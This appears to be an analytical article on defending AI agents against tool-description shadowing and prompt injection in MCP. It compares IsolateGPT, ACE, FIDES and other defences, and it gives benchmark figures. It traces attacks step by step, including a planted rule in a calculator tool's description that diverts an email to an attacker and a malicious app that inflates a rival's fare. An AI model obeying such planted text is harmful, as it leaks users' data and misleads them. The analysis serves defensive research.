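Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested a defence of this kind called Tool Filter. At the start of each task, a model removes the tools that the task doesn't seem to need. They tested it on AgentDojo, which simulates office, travel, banking and Slack applications and plants attacks in the data that tools return. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an agent with no defence and 20 against one with Tool Filter, presumably because the filter often removed a tool the attacker needed.

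To stop shadowing, the filter would have to remove the tool whose description contains the planted text. If a model chooses which tools to remove by reading every description, it reads the planted text before any tool is removed, and an attacker could write in the description of `add` that every email task requires `add`. A filter that read only the tools' names would avoid this but would probably choose less well. Even a perfect filter wouldn't help in the running example, because the user wants a sum and an email and so needs both tools.

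Filtering also makes the agent less flexible, because if it finds halfway through a task that it needs a tool that was filtered out, it can't use that tool unless the host lets it go back for more. Costa and colleagues don't report how many ordinary tasks the agent completed with Tool Filter, so the size of this drawback is unknown.

### A separate context for each tool

A host can also keep both tools but give their descriptions to separate models. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) gives each third-party tool, called an app in the paper, its own model, memory and process. A central hub interacts with the user and passes messages between apps. Ordinary code in the hub carries and checks these messages, so a planted instruction can't make that code send them elsewhere.

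By this design, the request to add two numbers and email Dana the total would go roughly as follows:

1. The hub's planning model reads the request and the descriptions of all installed apps, and picks the email app as the main one, with the calculator to assist.
2. The hub starts the email app's process and, with the user's permission, gives it the request and any data it needs.
3. The email app's model asks the hub for an addition, in a fixed format. It isn't told which app will do the sum.
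4. After the user agrees, the hub forwards the request to the calculator's process and brings back the answer, again with the user's agreement.
5. The email app's model fills in Dana's address and, once the user confirms, sends the message.

The false rule about `send_email` is in the calculator's process, which has no email tool, so the model that fills in the recipient never receives it.

Wu and colleagues showed the benefit of isolation with two ride-hailing apps, one of them malicious. The malicious app included an instruction for the model to add $10 to its competitor's fare. The attack worked in an ordinary shared context but failed in IsolateGPT. Isolation also helped with two apps that weren't malicious, a fiction-writing app whose instructions called for maximum imagination and a medical app whose instructions called for strict objectivity. When a user reported fatigue and pain,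 the agent with a shared context wrote a mixture of story and diagnosis, while IsolateGPT used only the medical app.

In 1,598 test attacks, apps tried to control each other or steal data. With GPT-4, 20.2 per cent succeeded when the apps shared a context. In IsolateGPT, 7.6 per cent reached a permission dialog, which always carried a warning. Their success would then depend on what the user clicked, which the study didn't test with real users.

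IsolateGPT took less than 30 per cent longer than the shared-context system on about three-quarters of the test queries, and did just as well on the tasks. The number of permission dialogs is probably a bigger drawback than the delay, because a task that uses several apps can require several dialogs.

The planning model is the weak point, since it still reads every app's description. Wu and colleagues assume that someone has vetted these descriptions. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) dropped that assumption and attacked IsolateGPT with the same two ride-hailing apps. The malicious app's description contained an instruction to leave the competing app out of fare comparisons, and the user saw only the malicious app's fare.

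The inflated fare also reappeared when the malicious app returned instructions as its result. The model that combined the two fares then reported a higher price for the honest app. So separate contexts protect the model that fills in a particular call, but tools can still interfere with one another wherever one model reads text from several of them.

### Training models to rank instructions

Developers can leave all the text in place and train the model to give text from tools less weight, an approach called an instruction hierarchy. This is the least disruptive defence because the agent keeps all its tools and the host needs no new components.

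If a model gives some instructions priority over others, the effect on shadowing depends on where tool descriptions rank. *MCPTox* put the poisoned description in the system prompt, which normally holds the developer's instructions. A model that ranked text by its position would give an unknown supplier's description the highest priority. To avoid this, the host would have to mark each description with its supplier, and the model would have to learn what each supplier may decide.

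Even a correct ranking helps only when instructions conflict, and the false story about mail proxies doesn't openly contradict the request to email Dana. The ranking also doesn't apply to a false value that contains no instruction, such as a wrong address.

Attacks rarely succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, but the study didn't test whether instruction ranking was the reason. Costa and colleagues argue that defences based on training or filters are probabilistic and so can't give strong assurance. That objection is more reasonable for a bank than for someone whose agent only manages a reading list.

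A monitor can also examine how the model reached a decision. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe MindGuard, which is designed to detect planted descriptions that trigger unrelated calls or alter arguments, and to trace each one to the responsible tool. If it works reliably, it would show investigators which description led to a call, which ordinary logs do not.

### Fixing the plan before reading about any tool

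ACE, the system that Li and colleagues propose in place of IsolateGPT, has a planning model that reads only the user's request. It doesn't know which tools are installed, so it invents placeholders for the functions it needs and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the running example, the program might be:

```
def main():
    total: str = NumberAdder(a=1240, b=385)
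    EmailSender(to="dana@example.com", body=total)
```

Dana's address is now in the plan, and no supplier's text has reached a model yet. ACE then fills in the placeholders:

1. It compares the installed tools' descriptions with each placeholder and keeps the similar ones.
2. A second model decides, for one tool and one placeholder at a time, whether the tool can do the job. It also works out how to convert the inputs.
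3. If several tools fit, ACE prefers the combination that needs the fewest privileges, such as access to files or the network, and breaks ties at random.
4. It checks the finished plan against rules about where confidential data may go.
5. It runs each tool in its own container and handles results only as data of the expected type. No model reads them.

When the second model considers `send_email`, it doesn't see the description of `add`, so the planted rule can't affect the recipient field. An instruction in a tool's result can't mislead a model either, because no model reads the result. Unlike IsolateGPT, ACE doesn't rely on trustworthy descriptions to protect the plan.

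Li and colleagues tested ACE on InjecAgent's 1,054 cases of instructions planted in tool results. None led ACE to call the attacker's tools. ACE also stopped the three attacks they had devised against IsolateGPT. These results are encouraging, but only one of the attacks used a tool description, so the case for ACE as a defence against shadowing rests mainly on its design.

ACE's defences make it less useful. It chose the right tool and ran it without error in 75.2 per cent of the InjecAgent cases with its best pair of models, and in 47.2 per cent with GPT-4o in both planning roles. Many failures happened because the invented placeholder didn't match any installed tool closely enough. ACE also handles only single requests and standalone tools. Li and colleagues leave follow-up requests and suites of related tools to future work.

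Some tasks don't suit a fixed plan. If the user writes "read Dana's message and do what she asks", the plan depends on text that ACE keeps away from its models.

Tools can also still compete to be chosen. An imitation of `send_email` would fit the `EmailSender` placeholder, and if it asked for the same privileges, ACE would pick it about half the time. Developers declare their own tools' privileges, so an imitator could also try to get picked by declaring fewer. ACE doesn't prevent `add` from returning the wrong total either.

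CaMeL, another system from 2025, also sets limits in code. Li and colleagues describe it as using a custom Python interpreter to enforce fine-grained permissions, called capabilities, that restrict how data and control flow while the agent answers a request.

### Tracking where each value came from

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a taint-tracking system that labels data by its source. Each piece of data gets an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can list the people allowed to read it. When FIDES combines data, the result is trusted only if every part was trusted, and only people allowed to read every part may read the result.

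It's usually impossible to tell which words in the context produced a model's output. FIDES therefore gives the output the combined label of everything the model read:

label of output = label of conversation ⊔ label of tool list

The symbol ⊔ stands for the combination just described. Before each call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues suggest two basic rules. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the call and its arguments are trusted, and it may send data only to people allowed to read it. The host can loosen the first rule for particular fields, for instance by allowing untrusted text in the body of an email while still requiring a trusted recipient.

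A simple version of this soon stops the agent from doing anything useful, because once an untrusted email enters the conversation, every later output is untrusted. FIDES avoids this by putting untrusted results in variables. The model receives only a variable name, such as `#read_emails_0`, which it can pass to another tool without reading the contents. If the emails need summarising, a second model with no tools does it, and the summary goes into another variable.

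When the plan depends on an email's content, FIDES can use the second model to answer a question with a very limited answer, such as whether the email requests a meeting. A yes or no carries one bit, which is too little to hold a planted instruction, so the policy can allow the planning model to read it.

The table compares planners using GPT-4o on AgentDojo. It leaves out attacks that the benchmark counted as successful but Costa and colleagues did not. The last four columns give the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

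| Planner | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Untrusted results always hidden, with policy | 0 | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 |
| FIDES without policy | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with policy | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

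The policy stopped every attack in every design, so the variables mainly affect how many tasks the agent can complete. With them, FIDES's completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher on average than that of the ordinary agent with the same checks, and 16 points higher with OpenAI's o1, which was better at using variables. FIDES still completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent, partly because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also what an attacker would want it to do.

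The perfect score depends on the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would be. A real host would have to label every field without that knowledge, and wrongly marking even one as trusted could let an attack through.

FIDES also doesn't aim for noninterference, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive for practical agents. It controls where data goes directly, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn a little about the data that led to those calls.

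### The email example in FIDES

FIDES treats tool descriptions as trusted. Costa and colleagues state this assumption openly, along with the assumption that the model and system messages are trusted. Their algorithms have the following consequence if `add` carries the planted rule and the model follows it:

1. The user's request enters the conversation as trusted. FIDES labels the tool list as trusted too, including the rule in the description of `add`.
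2. The model proposes `add` with the two numbers. Everything it read counts as trusted, so the call passes the check.
3. The calculator returns 1625. The host has labelled this supplier's results as untrusted, so FIDES puts the number in a variable.
4. The model proposes `send_email` with the attacker's address as the recipient and the variable as the body. The conversation and the tool list are both still labelled trusted, so the call and the address are as well.
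5. The policy requires a trusted call and recipient but allows an untrusted body. The host sends the email to the attacker.

FIDES quarantined the harmless number but let the planted rule through, so shadowing still works. The perfect score on AgentDojo doesn't contradict this, because AgentDojo only tests attacks placed in the data that tools return.

If the body came from a document that only the user and Dana may read, FIDES's second rule would block sending it to the attacker, whatever led the model to choose the address. The rule wouldn't protect the total, since nobody has marked that as confidential.

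A host could stop this attack by marking the tool list as untrusted whenever it includes a tool from an unvetted supplier, but this would make the agent much less useful. The formula already has a label for the list, so only that label would need to change. The list is part of every query to the model, so every output would then be untrusted too. The agent couldn't send email while the calculator was connected, because FIDES would block any email to Dana as well as the email to the attacker.

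A better fix is to show the model only trusted descriptions when it fills in `send_email`. This requires choosing the tools for each step before the model reads their descriptions, which is roughly what ACE does. Costa and colleagues also mention a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which messages influenced an output and regenerates it from those alone, so that the new output can have a less restrictive label. A host might do the same with descriptions and regenerate the email call without the text from `add`. The published method applies to messages, so it's unclear how well it would work for descriptions, and the extra queries would take time.

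### MCP's tool annotations

FIDES needs labels, and MCP already has a simple kind. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool. The malicious `add` tool from the email experiment has code that only adds two numbers, and the last column gives the accurate values of the hints for it.

| Hint | What "true" means | Default | Honest answer for `add` |
|---|---|---|---|
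| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change anything | False | True |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | True | False |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | True |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside people or systems | True | False |

The hints for the malicious `add` could all be accurate and make it look like the safest tool on the list, because hints describe what a tool's code does and the attack is in the tool's description.

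A server can also lie about a tool, as the Model Context Protocol maintainers point out, by declaring it read-only when it deletes files. During review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". The specification requires hosts to distrust these hints unless they trust the server. A hint from an unknown server therefore doesn't prove that a tool is safe, but a host loses little by believing one that makes it more careful, such as a warning that a tool is destructive.

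As of March 2026, hosts made limited use of the hints. The maintainers knew of no host that let users filter tools by them or showed them in approval dialogs. They described GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17 per cent of users turn on, as the nearest equivalent.

Five proposals for new labels were open at that point. The most relevant one covered trust and sensitivity and came from staff at GitHub and OpenAI who had found gaps while running MCP in their own products. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, set up a group to consider such proposals together, but the group can only make recommendations. The trust and sensitivity proposal was still a draft at the time.

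One of the group's open questions is whether tool results should carry their own labels. A single label on `search_emails` can't distinguish a colleague's message from a stranger's in the same inbox. FIDES labels individual fields of a result, so a host using FIDES with MCP would need similar labels from the servers it trusts.

### Marking a session as tainted

A host can make some use of tool-level labels without tracking each value. The maintainers describe a simple rule that works like this:

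1. The session starts out clean.
2. When a tool that reads outside content returns a result, the host marks the whole session as tainted.
3. From then on, the host blocks any call that could send data out, or asks the user to approve it.

After `search_emails` runs, for instance, the host would no longer run `send_email` automatically. A host can enforce this rule even if an attacker has completely fooled the model.

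In Costa and colleagues' tests, the ordinary agent with labels and policy also kept one label for the whole conversation, and its completion rate on the Slack tasks fell from 93.3 to 20.0 per cent. This gives an idea of how much the approach could reduce task completion. A host that asked for approval instead of blocking calls would lose fewer tasks, but users would see many more dialogs.

The rule also takes effect too late to stop shadowing, because the planted description is in the context before any tool returns a result. The host would have to treat the session as tainted from the moment the user connects an unvetted server. This creates the same difficulty as an untrusted tool list in FIDES, except that the user could still approve the email to Dana after checking the address.

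### What existing products cover

Most of these architectures are research prototypes. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh and colleagues, April 2026) compares 13 defences, including tools people can already install or buy and some academic systems, with a list of 49 attacks. It counts an attack as covered if the defence's design could reasonably detect, block or limit it. The researchers didn't run any of the defences, so the figures are best read as an upper limit on what they do in practice.

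By the paper's count, 11 of the 13 defences cover tool poisoning, but only four cover "cross-origin violation", the category closest to shadowing. The second number may be too low, because it leaves out Invariant Labs' scanner, which the paper describes as looking for cross-origin problems. The paper's tables are also inconsistent in places. One lists a product called ToolHive as covering every registry attack, and another lists it as covering none.

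The general pattern is more reliable than the individual figures. Most products inspect tools before use or monitor calls as they happen, and only two try to protect the model's choice of tools and arguments. Coverage is especially low in the host, where no product covers more than 38 per cent of the attacks. Rostamzadeh and colleagues suggest that developers have put defences where tools are easiest to inspect, not necessarily where they can stop an attack.

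They also name the registry as the part of the system that should act first against tool poisoning, and the server that runs the tools as the part that should act first against cross-origin violations. The second choice is questionable in the email experiment, because the email server received a valid call and had no way to check which recipient the user had named. Only the host had all three of the user's request, the planted description and the proposed call.

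### Who should fix it

Invariant Labs argued in April 2025 that MCP's security model assumes tool descriptions are trustworthy, and called this "a fundamental flaw" that needed work in the protocol, servers and clients. However, the Coalition for Secure AI quotes a version of the specification in which descriptions of a tool's behaviour "should be considered untrusted, unless obtained from a trusted server".

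Invariant Labs's argument is stronger if it is about how the protocol works in practice. The model has to read a tool's description to use the tool, so a host that follows the advice to distrust descriptions must still pass them to the model. The specification doesn't provide a safe way to do this. Each host has to invent its own, and most of the applications that Huang and colleagues tested didn't check descriptions before the model read them. Because so many hosts use the specification, changing it would be an efficient way to fix this shared problem. It could, for example, require hosts to show users the full description and ask for approval again when it changes. Invariant Labs also asked for stricter controls on data moving between servers.

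The maintainers' best argument is that a protocol can't enforce such limits. It carries messages between programs, and a malicious server can ignore any rule about what it should send. But everything the model reads passes through the host, which also carries out every call. The maintainers therefore want developers to put firm guarantees in controls that don't depend on a server's honesty or a model's judgement, such as sandboxes and network restrictions. They add that any label that's useful only if true belongs in the authorisation system, the connection or the running software. A new field in the protocol might do harm if hosts took an attacker's label as proof of safety.

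The research systems IsolateGPT, ACE and FIDES all put their checks in the software around the model, and none relies on a malicious server to cooperate, which supports the maintainers' view of where enforcement has to happen. But the maintainers' examples don't cover shadowing. Neither sandboxing `add` nor blocking its network access would have stopped the diverted email. The host needs to control what the model reads or who receives each email, and both controls are harder to build than a sandbox.

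Invariant Labs is right that protocol support would make this easier for hosts. A host already knows which server sent each description, but only a trusted server can identify which messages in an inbox came from strangers. A standard label for results would let the server pass that information to the host. The label wouldn't restrain a malicious server, but it would give the host better information from honest ones.

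The supplier of `send_email` can add its own safeguard without waiting for either side. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that hosts generally let users turn off confirmation prompts, and suggests that organisations lock that setting or have the server ask for confirmation itself. A server can do this with MCP's elicitation feature, which lets it request input from the user through the host. The email server could show the recipient's address and wait for approval before sending. The user would have one more dialog to read, but it would appear even if they had turned off the host's prompts.
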